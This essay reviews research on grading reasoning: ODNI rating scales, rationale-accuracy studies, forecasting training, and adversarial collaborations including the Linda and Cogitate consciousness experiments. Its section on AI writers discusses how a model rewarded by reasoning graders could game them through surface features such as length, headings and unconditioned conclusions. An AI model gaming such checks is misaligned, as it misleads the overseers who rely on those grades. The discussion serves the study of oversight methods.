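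Early results from Stromer-Galley, Rossini and colleagues (2018) suggested that people reason better with a light structure than with a rigid one. The team then tested this in an experiment, published online in 2020, with American graduates recruited through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. One group worked on written cases unaided, a second followed a technique with a fixed order of steps, and a third used TRACE, which supports the analysis but lets users choose the order. The TRACE group produced the "higher quality" reasoning, meaning that its written answers did better under the researchers' codebook and case keys.

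This result is more encouraging than those of most ACH trials, but it concerns a different outcome. British trainees who used ACH learned which evidence mattered, but their answers didn't become more accurate, and TRACE could in principle have a similar effect. Some people in a control condition were also able to add comments to the source material, which affected 40 cases and made the comparison slightly less clean.

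In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman say that grades like these are useful only if different graders apply the standards consistently, the standards capture good reasoning, and good reasoning leads to more accurate judgments. They were writing about the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies and grades their reports.

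### How American agencies grade a report

ODNI bases its grading on Intelligence Community Directive 203. The 2015 text, ODNI's *ICD 203*, applies the same standards to writing reports and to evaluating them. An amendment to ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires agencies to train analysts in these standards every year. The five main standards are objectivity, political independence, timeliness, use of the available sources, and good tradecraft (van Gelder, *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, 2019).

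Tradecraft has nine parts. A report should describe the quality of its sources, explain its uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives, show its relevance to the reader, argue logically, explain any change from earlier judgments, make accurate judgments, and use visual information where appropriate. ODNI's rating scale describes what counts as poor, fair, good or excellent for most of these parts. Two evaluators grade each report independently, then discuss their grades, and a third checks the result.

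An evaluator usually can't know whether a judgment is accurate, so in the version of the scale that Marcoci and colleagues tested, the evaluator instead marks the judgment as unclear, conditioned or unconditioned. These marks earn 0, 2 and 3 points under the simpler of their two scoring systems. An analyst who states a false conclusion without conditions can therefore get full marks under "makes accurate judgments".

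### How many graders a stable score needs

Marcoci and colleagues first gave the scale to 41 postgraduate students who were familiar with marking schemes but not with intelligence work. The students graded 27 reports on invented problems, with three students grading each report. The researchers measured agreement between the students with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the reports. It runs from 0 to 1 and was only 0.29 here.

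Another 36 students spent 45 minutes in small groups grading a practice report and agreeing on its marks before they graded alone. Their agreement score was 0.61, which researchers conventionally call good. But the score is based on only ten reports, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from below zero to 0.89. The researchers had also chosen reports on which the first students agreed least, so agreement would probably have risen somewhat even without training.

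When Marcoci and colleagues gave more weight to the marks for evidence and reasoning, agreement fell to 0.49 among the trained students and to zero among the untrained ones.

In a larger trial, fifteen people with experience marking essays trained on the scale for two hours, then each graded the same 64 reports.

| Graders averaged | Reliability of the average score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
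| 3 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

These figures roughly follow a standard formula, kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the reliability of one grader and k is the number of graders. With r at 0.37, it takes about six graders to pass 0.75, the usual threshold for "excellent". A single grader's score is too noisy to use for accepting or rejecting a report. Removing a bad criterion can reduce the number of graders needed. Without the marks for visual information, three graders reached 0.76, almost as high as six graders using the full scale.

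Some graders complained that the scale rewarded box-ticking. A report could earn marks for putting its evidence and assumptions under separate headings, even if it put little under them, and one that didn't address the question could still score highly for presenting a clear message. Graders also felt obliged to penalise a report more for explaining a probability badly than for not explaining it at all.

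Some evidence suggests that the scale measures what experienced readers mean by good reasoning. In the student experiments, scores correlated with experienced evaluators' ratings at 0.29 without the practice session and 0.61 with it. But these evaluators belonged to the research team behind the platform used to write the reports, and their ratings, like the scores, were opinions about quality. Marcoci and colleagues left the link between good reasoning and accuracy for later work.

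### Whether better reasoning means a better answer

Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, tested that link on questions with known answers. Teams of 5 to 21 people had 48 hours to work on 17 problems, which included solving logic puzzles, identifying where and when a photograph was taken, and estimating the number of sweets in a jar. They wrote 279 rationales for their answers. Graders then saw two rationales for the same problem and chose the one that justified its answer better.

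When one of two answers was more accurate, 218 novices chose its rationale 62.2% of the time and six experts in logic or the psychology of reasoning chose it 74.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The experts graded only nine of the problems. On those nine, the gap was narrower, at about 76% for experts and 66% for novices, under a slightly different way of scoring accuracy. Agreement between graders was 81% among experts and 71% among novices.

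So the quality of an argument is some evidence of whether the answer is right. But an expert who relied on it would still pick the worse answer about a quarter of the time, and the method can't show that either answer is good enough to accept. The averages also hide large differences between problems.

| Problem | Share of answers correct | Novices chose the more accurate answer | Experts chose the more accurate answer |
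|---|---|---|---|
| First critical reasoning problem | 78% | 87% | 96% |
| Second critical reasoning problem | 86% | 36% | not tested |
| Identifying the source of a text | 17% | 74% | not tested |
| Sweets in a jar | 23% | 51% | not tested |
| Simple probability problem | 7% | 52% | 44% |

Most teams answered the second critical reasoning problem correctly, yet novices usually preferred the rationale for the wrong answer. Few teams identified the source of the text, but novices judged the teams' rationales well, perhaps because a correct source is easy to recognise once somebody has named it. Reasoning about a hard problem can therefore still be graded, and it may matter more whether a reader can check the crucial step without having solved the problem.

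The probability problem shows what happens when the reader can't or doesn't do this. A person comes from one of two groups of 100 people and truthfully says they have no flying licence. In group A, 20% have a licence, and in group B, 60% do. How likely is it that the person belongs to group A?

One team counted 80 people without a licence in group A and 40 in group B, and correctly answered 80/120, or 67%. Another team defined its symbols, stated Bayes' theorem and calculated 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 25%. The arithmetic is correct, but 25% is the probability that somebody who *has* a licence is in group A. This team also gave 75% for group B, so its answers add up to 100% and pass a coherence check. Apart from a joke in the last line, its rationale looks more rigorous than the correct one.

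*Help improve reasoning evaluation in intelligence organisations* calls an analysis well reasoned if its arguments "establish the stated conclusion". The 25% answer fails that test, but to see this, a grader has to notice that the calculation answers a different question, which is almost as hard as solving the problem. This is the main difficulty with grading reasoning, and more graders would not remove it. A checklist that covers only whether an argument has the right parts is easy to apply but misses this error, while a stricter standard requires much of the knowledge the overseer was supposed to do without.

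 This is the main difficulty with grading reasoning, and more graders would not remove it.

### Training that outcomes could test

Forecasting tournaments avoid the difficulty by scoring the answers once events have settled them. In 2011, IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, began a tournament in which five university-based groups forecast events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a given date. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports experiments that the winning group, the Good Judgment Project, ran on 199 questions during the first two years.

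In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned forecasters to probability training, scenario training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to imagine more possible futures, use decision trees and avoid giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 1. Probability training taught them to begin with a reference class (how often similar events have happened), average estimates from models, polls and expert panels, and extrapolate trends. It also warned against overconfidence, confirmation bias and neglect of base rates.

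The tournament added up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so its Brier scores run from 0 to 2, and on a yes-or-no question they are double those defined earlier. Always saying 50% on such questions would score 0.50. These are the averages for people who worked alone, on questions that stayed open for at least a month:

| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
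| Year 1, none | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1, scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Year 1, probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Year 2, none | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Year 2, probability | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

A gain of 0.02 to 0.04 is modest, but a lot for 45 minutes of teaching. In Year 1, untrained forecasters' scores for the first week a question was open were only 0.06 better than the score for always forecasting 50% on yes-or-no questions. Training still helped after Mellers and colleagues adjusted for how early and how often people forecast. Over four years of tournaments, probability training improved scores by 6% to 12%. Working in a team often helped more. In the last week of Year 1 questions, untrained team members scored 0.22, compared with 0.31 for untrained people working alone.

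The experiments tested the course as a package, so they can't show which lesson improved accuracy. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to say which principles they had used, and forecasts that cited comparison classes were more accurate. The forecasters chose when to use the principle, so this is only suggestive evidence that it helps. Still, comparison classes supply base rates, which the ACH matrix has no place for.

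The evidence for this training is much better than for ACH or TRACE, but it comes from a particular kind of question. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that IARPA wanted questions that would resolve soon, about events that experts considered between 10% and 90% likely. They expect the benefit to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and say that nobody knows how rare events must be before it disappears. The tournaments didn't test questions that might never resolve, such as the origin of Covid-19, though it is reasonable to think that base rates help with those too.

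### When the writer is an AI system

Grading reasoning is likely to be less informative about AI answers than about human ones, because a language model can easily produce some of the clues that graders can use, such as length. On the nine problems that both experts and novices graded, Marcoci and colleagues found that accuracy correlated at 0.41 with experts' preferences, 0.34 with novices' preferences and 0.27 with the number of words in the rationale. Longer rationales may have come from teams that had worked harder, but a language model can write 500 fluent words for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

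Marcoci and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict graders' preferences from 121 features of the text, such as its length and its use of words like "however". For rationales outside its training data, the model's predictions had a correlation of more than 0.5 with graders' actual preferences. This suggests that a system trained to please graders could partly succeed by imitating those features alone. It doesn't prove that graders were responding to the features, since better arguments may contain more of them.

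Researchers have already automated this kind of grading. One recent metric scores a model's written reasoning for the components of a good argument and for signs that the model is monitoring its own thinking. In tests on 26,300 answers from seven reasoning models, its scores correlated with benchmark accuracy at 0.74. Using the metric as a reward in training also gave better results than rewarding accuracy alone.

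These results support grading AI reasoning, but they don't settle whether it would work for oversight. Benchmark accuracy describes a whole set of answers, so a high correlation could arise because better models write better-structured arguments. An overseer needs to know whether a given model's arguments are worse when its answers are wrong. The benchmarks also had answer keys, so the researchers could have noticed if training had made the arguments tidier but the answers worse. Nobody could make that comparison on an unsettled question, and a model rewarded under a scale like ODNI's might learn to use clear headings, mention an alternative and state its conclusion without conditions.

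## What scientists report from adversarial collaborations

Adversarial collaboration is joint study by scientists who disagree, and it makes use of their motive to find each other's mistakes. Anyone grading the tidy 25% answer in the flying-licence problem had little reason to look for its mistake, but a rival who had publicly argued for 67% would have had a strong reason.

Journals normally handle such disputes with a critique, a reply and a rejoinder. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls this "angry science". He complains that critics usually attack the weakest argument in a caricature of the other side, and that hardly anyone concedes anything.

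### How the procedure works

Kahneman gave the method its name and drafted an early protocol for it. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, published a revised version after trying it out. In outline, the two sides should:

1. State the disagreement in terms that both accept, and look for results that would change each side's mind at least somewhat.
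2. Appoint an arbiter whom both trust, who settles arguments about the design and keeps control of the data.
3. Agree on the measures and the other details of a first study. If they disagree about an unpublished result, they should repeat that experiment too.
4. Write down their predictions, including how they would interpret a result they don't expect. The arbiter keeps the record, because people misremember what they predicted. Many researchers now also register their predictions publicly.
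5. Accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and let each side propose one more.
6. Publish jointly whatever the result, with separate discussions of a fixed length if they still disagree. If one side refuses to cooperate, the arbiter may publish with the other.

The written predictions are the main protection against bias because they commit people to an interpretation before anyone knows which side it will help. The extra experiments let a side follow up a real surprise, but they also weaken this protection somewhat by giving that side another chance to rescue a theory that has just failed.

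### From goal-setting to Linda the bank teller

Mellers and colleagues presented this as a new method. Four months later, an *Erratum* (2001) in the same journal acknowledged that Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had used much the same method in 1988.

Latham and Erez disagreed about whether people work harder towards a goal they have helped to set, and each had experiments to back their view. *It Was Science at Its Best*, the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology's look back at the study, describes how the two went through each other's methods with Locke as mediator. They found differences that the published papers had left out. For example, Latham's experimenters thanked people for taking part and called the goal "difficult but attainable", while Erez's simply told people what score to reach.

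Latham and Erez then designed two experiments each. They came to agree that a goal works as well when the experimenter assigns and justifies it as when people help to set it. Most of the other differences they had listed had little effect, or changed people's commitment but not their performance. Some disagreement remained, but they probably could not have found the unreported differences by reading each other's papers.

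The 2001 collaboration was about a famous mistake people make when they read a description of a woman named Linda. She is 31 and outspoken, and was deeply concerned with discrimination as a student. Most people think Linda is more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had argued that people judge by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist. Ralph Hertwig suspected that the wording partly explained the answers. "Bank tellers and active feminists" can mean everyone in either group, just as "we invited friends and colleagues" doesn't mean only colleagues who are also friends. People who read it that way make no mistake when they give it a higher number than "bank tellers."

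Barbara Mellers arbitrated between Hertwig and Kahneman. Students estimated how many of 100 people like Linda would fit a description, and different groups saw different descriptions. Both men expected the wording "bank tellers who are feminists" to remove the mistake of giving higher estimates for feminist bank tellers than for bank tellers. They disagreed about Hertwig's proposed wording, "bank tellers and are feminists." Hertwig expected it to remove the mistake too, and Kahneman expected the mistake to persist.

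In the first experiment, people also estimated the number of high school teachers. Hertwig dropped this additional category in his extra experiment, and Kahneman included five such categories in his.

| Description | Average estimate with one extra category | With none | With five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
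| Bank tellers "who are" feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |

With one extra category, Kahneman was right about "and are", but both men were wrong about "who are". Without that category, the mistake disappeared for both of Hertwig's wordings, which astonished Kahneman. With five extra categories, the mistake came back.

Kahneman suggested that the pattern arose because extra categories encourage people to compare resemblances, whereas people who see one description alone read it more carefully. He admitted that he thought of this only after seeing the results. Hertwig pointed out that adding five categories lowered the estimate for bank tellers from 21.4 to 14.3 but hardly changed the one for "and are", so the choice of categories might produce the apparent mistake. Kahneman considered the ambiguity explanation "conclusively rejected" by two of the experiments, but Hertwig thought it was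 too early to say. The data don't show who is right, partly because participants in the five-category experiment also ranked the categories first and were students from a different university.

Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, who were not part of the dispute, later repeated the study in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They found no support for Hertwig's explanation. They found the mistake again with Linda, but not with James, the subject of a parallel story, so FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a database of replications, records the outcome as mixed.

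### Why adversaries seldom concede

"People don't change their minds," Kahneman says in the lecture. His main example is a disagreement with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment and get her to agree beforehand that the result he expected would contradict her theory. The result would come out as he had predicted, but within minutes she would explain why it fitted her theory. When she finally designed a test of his theory, he also explained why the result fitted his.

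Kahneman says people seem to become cleverer once they have a result to explain away, which he calls the "15 IQ point" benefit. Before the result is in, it is easier to agree provisionally that it would count against one's theory than to find the extra assumption that would save the theory. Afterwards, one can work backwards from the result to find that assumption. If this is right, people can break their agreements in good faith. Kahneman predicted that the theorists in a large collaboration on consciousness would do so.

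Kahneman still thought the method was worthwhile even if neither side conceded, because scientists choose experiments they expect to support their views, often without noticing, while an opponent pushes for ones that might prove them wrong. In all three of his experimental collaborations, the results were messy and both sides had made wrong predictions. He came to see this as a good outcome because it exposes weaknesses in both theories.

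### What participants say

In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked people who had taken part in adversarial collaborations about their experience. They identified 18 projects, including one whose members had given up on a joint paper, and contacted all 87 participants. Twenty-nine people from 13 projects replied.

Most of the scientists found adversarial collaborations harder than their other projects. Most also thought the work was better, and none thought it was worse. They reported little conflict. 27 of the 29 would do it again, although nine of those had reservations.

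Ten people (about 34%) reported that beliefs had changed, 7 (24%) reported no change, and 12 (41%) gave answers that Isch and colleagues coded as complicated. The question was whether "either of you" had shifted, so the 34% isn't the share who changed their own minds. Those who reported a change said either that both sides had moved about equally or that the opponent had moved towards them. Nobody said that the results favoured the opponent, and five people complained that the opponent hadn't moved far enough.

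No survey respondent reported having lost, which would be surprising if one side had clearly won in several of these projects. Perhaps neither side won. One arbiter of several collaborations had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but didn't think the results had called for it. The losers may also not have replied, or not have recognised that they had lost. The survey results are consistent with all three explanations.

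The survey also has a serious survivorship problem, because nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. The low rate of conflict therefore describes only projects that finished or nearly did, and many disputes never get that far. In *Adversarial Collaborations*, a newsletter exchange with Clark, Chris Ferguson argues that collaborations work best between people who like each other and don't mind being wrong, but that in many fields the opponents have spent years trying to destroy each other. A company that wanted rival experts to examine an AI system's answers on abortion or gun control would probably find that they were hostile in this way.

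The answers are also self-reports. People who have put unusual effort into a project may overrate it, and Isch and colleagues measured neither the quality of the studies nor the changes in belief. The oldest project on their list dates from 1988, so some participants may have been recalling what they believed decades ago. It would be better to ask participants for their views before and after a project. *Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies* compares research teams' views before and after they analysed data on whether religious people report greater well-being. Confidence in the hypothesis rose in 45% of the teams, fell in 10% and stayed the same in 45%.

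Two of the survey's three authors, Philip Tetlock and Cory Clark, founded an organisation that promotes adversarial collaboration, and they had co-written one of the projects they surveyed.

### A collaboration about changing one's mind

Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) reported that project in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether conservatives hold on to their beliefs more rigidly than liberals. Some say they do, others say both sides are equally rigid, and a third camp says rigidity is mainly a problem at the political extremes. Bowes and colleagues brought all three camps together.

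The collaborators began by listing 44 ways researchers had measured rigidity. Each rival separately rated how good every measure was and whether it also measured ideology, as many dogmatism questionnaires do. After discussion, the only measure everyone approved was how far people change a belief when they see evidence.

The rivals then wrote pairs of political statements, each with one statement friendly to the left and one friendly to the right. In one pair, the statements were that the national economy does better under Democratic presidents and that state economies do better under Republican governors. The rivals tested the statements and possible sources for the evidence on 2,012 people, then kept the balanced pairs and the sources that liberals and conservatives trusted about equally. A moderator who hadn't published as first author for any of the camps analysed the data.

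In the two main studies, a total of 6,181 Americans rated the accuracy of some of the statements from 0 to 100, read evidence in favour of them, and rated them again. Liberals moved 20.4 points towards the evidence in one study and 14.7 in the other, while conservatives moved 17.7 and 12.8. People with more extreme views also moved slightly less. In the combined data, an increase of one standard deviation in extremity went with 1.0 to 1.5 points less movement, and the same increase in conservatism with 0.6 to 1.0 points less. When the researchers measured conservatism by people's feelings about specific issues, they found no significant relationship between it and movement.

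The rivals agree on these numbers but interpret them differently. Those who think conservatives are more rigid can point out that the differences run in the same direction in both studies, while those who think the two sides are equally rigid can reply that the differences are close to zero. Bowes and colleagues deliberately did not agree on how large a difference would matter, because they thought any cut-off would be arbitrary. That seems like a mistake, since an arbitrary cut-off that everyone has accepted is more useful than an argument about cut-offs after the results are in. If they had agreed beforehand that a gap of less than five points between liberals and conservatives counted as no difference, both studies would have supported the view that the sides are equally rigid.

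Giving every rival a veto over the measures produces one that nobody can easily disown, but it leaves out the other 43, some of which may have produced the larger effects that started the argument. The remaining measure also counts more movement as less rigidity, however weak the evidence. In the earlier study, the evidence was little more than a sentence saying that research at some university had found the statement to be true, so somebody who moves 40 points after reading it may just be gullible.

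### How far psychologists move

Judging whether people change their minds too little requires a standard for how much they should change them. *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021) used a standard based on Bayes' theorem. The participants were 1,096 psychologists, who did not have to collaborate with anyone. They read summaries of up to three published experiments, estimated the size of each effect, and gave the probability that it was more than trivial (larger than a tenth of a standard deviation). A year or more later, they saw the results of many laboratories repeating the experiments and answered again.

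McDiarmid treated each psychologist's first answers as a bell curve of possible effect sizes, with mean m₀ and standard deviation s₀. The replication gave a second curve, with mean m₁ and standard error s₁. An ideal reasoner who trusts the replication combines the two, giving more weight to the narrower curve:

combined mean = (m₀/s₀² + m₁/s₁²) / (1/s₀² + 1/s₁²)

Suppose a psychologist expects an effect of 0.25 and is 85% sure that it exceeds 0.1, which implies a standard deviation of 0.145. The replication then finds an effect of 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance, about 48 for the psychologist's belief and 400 for the replication, gives a combined mean of 0.07 and a standard deviation of 0.047. The psychologist's confidence that the effect exceeds 0.1 should therefore drop from 85% to 27%.

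These are the average probabilities that the psychologists actually gave:

| Replication result | Before | After | Bayesian standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should lower confidence | 63% | 28% | 5% |
| Should raise confidence | 68% | 80% | 97% |

So the psychologists changed their beliefs a lot, but only about 60% as much as they should have when the evidence was against the effect and 40% as much when it was in favour. The standard assumes complete trust in the replication, which is a lot to ask. Roughly, an average of 28% would be reasonable for people who thought there was a 40% chance that the replication was uninformative. But distrust doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Even when psychologists gave the replication the best possible ratings for quality and similarity to the original, they ended at 17% when the standard was 4%, and at 83% when it was 98%.

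McDiarmid found little sign that people were protecting favourite findings. Among psychologists who started out equally confident, those who wanted a finding to hold up lowered their confidence slightly less. People who considered themselves experts on confirmation bias did no better than others. Gordon and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Can scientists change their minds?*, a commentary on the journal version of the study, likewise conclude that personal investment did not undermine updating. Researchers may instead fall short because they use crude rules. Van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues (2023), in *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?*, found that psychologists' belief in a theory rose with the number of statistically significant results. Counting those results ignores much of the information that the Bayesian calculation uses.

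One result contradicts Kahneman's experience with Treisman. McDiarmid asked a random subset of the psychologists to predict how their beliefs would change in response to six possible replication results. When the real results arrived, their beliefs changed more, on average, than they had predicted.

The two accounts are probably compatible, because most of McDiarmid's psychologists were presumably judging other people's work, while Kahneman and Treisman were defending their own. Kahneman thought a theory's failure eventually becomes obvious to everyone except perhaps the theorist. This is fairly good news for oversight, because the person who has to change their mind is usually an overseer reading the argument, not someone making it.

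### Better design, fairer interpretation, better calibration

Advocates of adversarial collaboration tend to run together several claims that have quite different support.

The best-supported claim about adversarial collaboration is that it improves the design of studies. Latham and Erez found differences in procedure that neither had reported, and the camps in the rigidity project threw out dozens of measures that at least one camp thought unfair. Arbiters told Isch and colleagues that they could see what each team would have done without its opponents, and that the teams would have reached confident and contradictory results. But these are case histories and opinions, without a control group of similar disputes that researchers handled in the usual way. Bowes and colleagues suggest checking whether collaborations find smaller effects than both sides' earlier papers, as replications tend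 to. That would be informative, but it wouldn't be a randomised comparison, and smaller effects aren't necessarily more accurate.

There is less reason to think that the method makes people interpret results more fairly. In both the Linda and the rigidity collaborations, the participants accepted the same numbers but still interpreted them differently. A joint paper at least presents the interpretations side by side, so readers can see which parts of the dispute are about data. Neither project could show whether collaborating made either interpretation less biased, because neither had a comparison with how the same people would have interpreted the same results without it. McDiarmid comes closest by randomly assigning people to predict their own reactions or not, which isolates one step of the procedure. But the averages in the table combine the people who made predictions with those who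 didn't, so they don't show whether that step helped.

None of this work provides direct evidence on calibration. The Linda and rigidity collaborations and the survey did not score the scientists' own probabilities against outcomes. McDiarmid collected probabilities but compared them with a model's answer instead of a known truth, and the participants hadn't collaborated. A proper test would randomly assign pairs of rivals to collaborate or to exchange critiques, have all of them forecast the results of experiments not yet run, and compare the two groups' Brier scores.

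## Two disputes taken to joint experiments: consciousness and minority faces

Without a randomised trial, one can compare collaborations that ended differently. In 2025, after seven years of work, a test of two theories of consciousness produced evidence against both, but neither side gave up its theory. A year later, psychologists who had argued in print about how people perceive minority faces reported that a joint study had brought their views closer.

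### What two theories of consciousness predicted

In 2022, Bayne and the neuroscientist Anil Seth listed 22 theories of how the brain produces experience, and two years later a writer with looser criteria counted more than 200 (Bayne, 2025, *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown*). A collaboration called Cogitate picked two of the most prominent theories.

Integrated information theory (IIT), developed by Giulio Tononi, holds that consciousness is a network's capacity to influence itself as a whole, beyond what its separate parts do. Its supporters think the network with the most of this capacity in the human brain probably lies towards the back of the cortex.

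Global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), advocated by Stanislas Dehaene, holds that information becomes conscious when the brain suddenly amplifies it and broadcasts it to many regions at once. Its supporters call this amplification "ignition" and give a central role to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain.

Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) report the experiment in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They had to spot particular targets, such as one face and one object. When those were the targets, letters didn't matter to the task, so the brain's response to a letter should mostly reflect seeing it.

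The researchers recorded brain activity in three ways because each method has a weakness that the others partly make up for. Functional MRI (120 people) shows fairly precisely where activity happens but is slow. Magnetoencephalography, or MEG (102 people), detects the brain's magnetic fields quickly but locates them less precisely. Electrodes inside the skull are fast and precise, but the 34 people who had them were epilepsy patients whose doctors had placed the electrodes for medical reasons.

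Proponents of both theories helped design the study. They and the neutral researchers registered in advance the predictions, what would count as a pass or a fail, and how everyone would interpret either result. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. For MRI and MEG, the team tuned its methods on a third of the data and tested the predictions on the rest.

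Neutral teams were supposed to collect and analyze all the data, but the separation wasn't quite complete. The project's own history, ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, lists Melanie Boly as both a proponent of IIT and a principal investigator at Wisconsin, one of the electrode sites, though other people collected and checked the data there.

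### Which predictions failed

| Question | IIT's prediction | Result | GNWT's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where can one read off what a person sees? | Best at the back, and the front adds nothing | Passed | The prefrontal cortex too | Category yes, orientation doubtful |
| What happens while a picture stays on the screen? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | Passed, but not for orientation | Prefrontal ignition when it appears and again when it disappears | Only when it appears |
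| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, throughout the experience | Failed | The prefrontal cortex and specialised visual areas, briefly | Failed on the registered measure |

On the first question, the researchers trained software to tell from the electrode signals whether a person was looking at a face or an object. It was right more than 95% of the time with signals from the back of the brain and about 70% of the time with prefrontal signals (guessing would give 50%). But the prefrontal signals from the electrodes showed no sign of which way a face was turned. Decoding this from MEG was slightly better than chance (35% against 33%), but that may only be signal leaking forward from the back of the brain. The people in the scanner could see which way each face was turned, so defenders of GNWT need to explain why the workspace apparently didn't represent it.

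GNWT's clearest failure was its prediction about the moment a picture disappears. A person's experience changes then, so the workspace should update, but none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of responses. Weak equipment probably doesn't explain this, because many of the same electrodes responded strongly when the picture appeared, and the same analysis found the predicted pattern in ten electrodes in visual areas.

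The worst result for IIT was the lack of sustained synchrony. The theory's supporters expected areas that specialise in faces or objects to stay synchronised with early visual areas, in a fast rhythm, for as long as the picture was visible. The researchers found only brief synchrony, in slower rhythms, and the initial response to the picture explained most of it.

GNWT's own synchrony prediction failed on the measure that both sides had registered. It did better on a measure the researchers tried afterwards. With that measure, they found brief connections between the prefrontal cortex and visual areas at about the predicted time. An exploratory result like this is a good reason to run another experiment, but it shouldn't override the failure on the registered measure.

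IIT's passes are less impressive than the table suggests. Of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain, 25 tracked how long the picture lasted. Among the 53 that responded selectively to faces, only 8 did. This was enough to pass because Ferrante and colleagues had chosen lenient rules, under which a theory avoided failing if it succeeded on any one feature, such as category. The first prediction also wasn't critical for IIT, whose supporters care about information as it exists for the network itself, which may differ from what an outside observer can decode. A failure on that prediction would therefore have counted less against IIT than against GNWT.

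A more basic problem with the passes is that every picture was easy to see, so the experiment never compared conscious with unconscious perception. Visual areas might respond to a picture for as long as it is there even if consciousness depends on something else entirely. Ferrante and colleagues accept that some people will say they tracked the processing of pictures rather than consciousness. They answer that they wanted to challenge the theories, and that strong, visible pictures are ideal for this. That seems right about the failures, but the passes count for little because the pictures were so easy to see.

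### How the theorists read the result

The IIT proponents acknowledged that their synchrony prediction had failed, but gave several reasons why the theory might still be right. Only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The relevant rhythm might be slower than they had thought. The researchers had included electrodes that the registered plan would have left out. Small eye movements after the first half-second might also have shifted the activity to different cells.

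Some of these are good points. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge the shortage of electrodes, although they also report that using only the active electrodes gave similar results. Still, before the data came in, the leaders of both theories had agreed that this combination of methods was the most conclusive available. The objections look like the explaining away that Kahneman, who advised the project, had predicted.

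The same proponents took the other results as support for their main claim, that the back of the cortex is sufficient for consciousness and the prefrontal cortex is unnecessary. The experiment can't show this, because every participant had a working prefrontal cortex and nobody disabled it to test whether they would still experience seeing a face.

Supporters of GNWT have also published their own reading of the data, according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026). Ferrante and colleagues point out that the theory could be made to fit the results by limiting what the prefrontal cortex broadcasts to abstract content, such as categories. This would save the theory but narrow its scope, since it was supposed to explain conscious content in general.

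The neutral researchers declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. This was typical of adversarial collaborations, which Isch and colleagues found most often produced a deeper understanding of the problem but no clear winner. But part of the reason Cogitate had no clear winner was avoidable. The collaborators had agreed on a pass mark for each prediction and on which predictions mattered more, but they had no formula for combining the results into an overall score, which Ferrante and colleagues say is urgently needed. The rivals in the study of political rigidity, by contrast, lacked a cut-off for a single number.

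One proponent of IIT, the neuroscientist Christof Koch, did concede a bet. In 1998, he had wagered a crate of wine with the philosopher David Chalmers that science would locate consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Koch paid up on stage in New York in 2023, at the meeting where the team announced its first results, as Seth recounts in Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025). The bet was about whether the question would be settled by then, so losing it didn't require Koch to give up IIT.

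### The quarrel over whether IIT is science

After that meeting, a fierce public argument broke out over whether IIT was a scientific theory, with critics calling it pseudoscience. In his Nautilus article, Seth says the charge was unwarranted but also criticizes how IIT's supporters defended it.

Both sides of the dispute over whether IIT is pseudoscience can cite Cogitate. IIT's supporters committed to predictions that could fail, and one did, which is unusual for pseudoscience. A critic can reply that the failed prediction came from a conjecture about where in the brain the right sort of network is, and that the experiment never tested the theory's mathematical core. Ferrante and colleagues similarly say that the cores of both theories are difficult to test directly, and that theorists can respond to bad results by changing the proposed biology and keeping the core.

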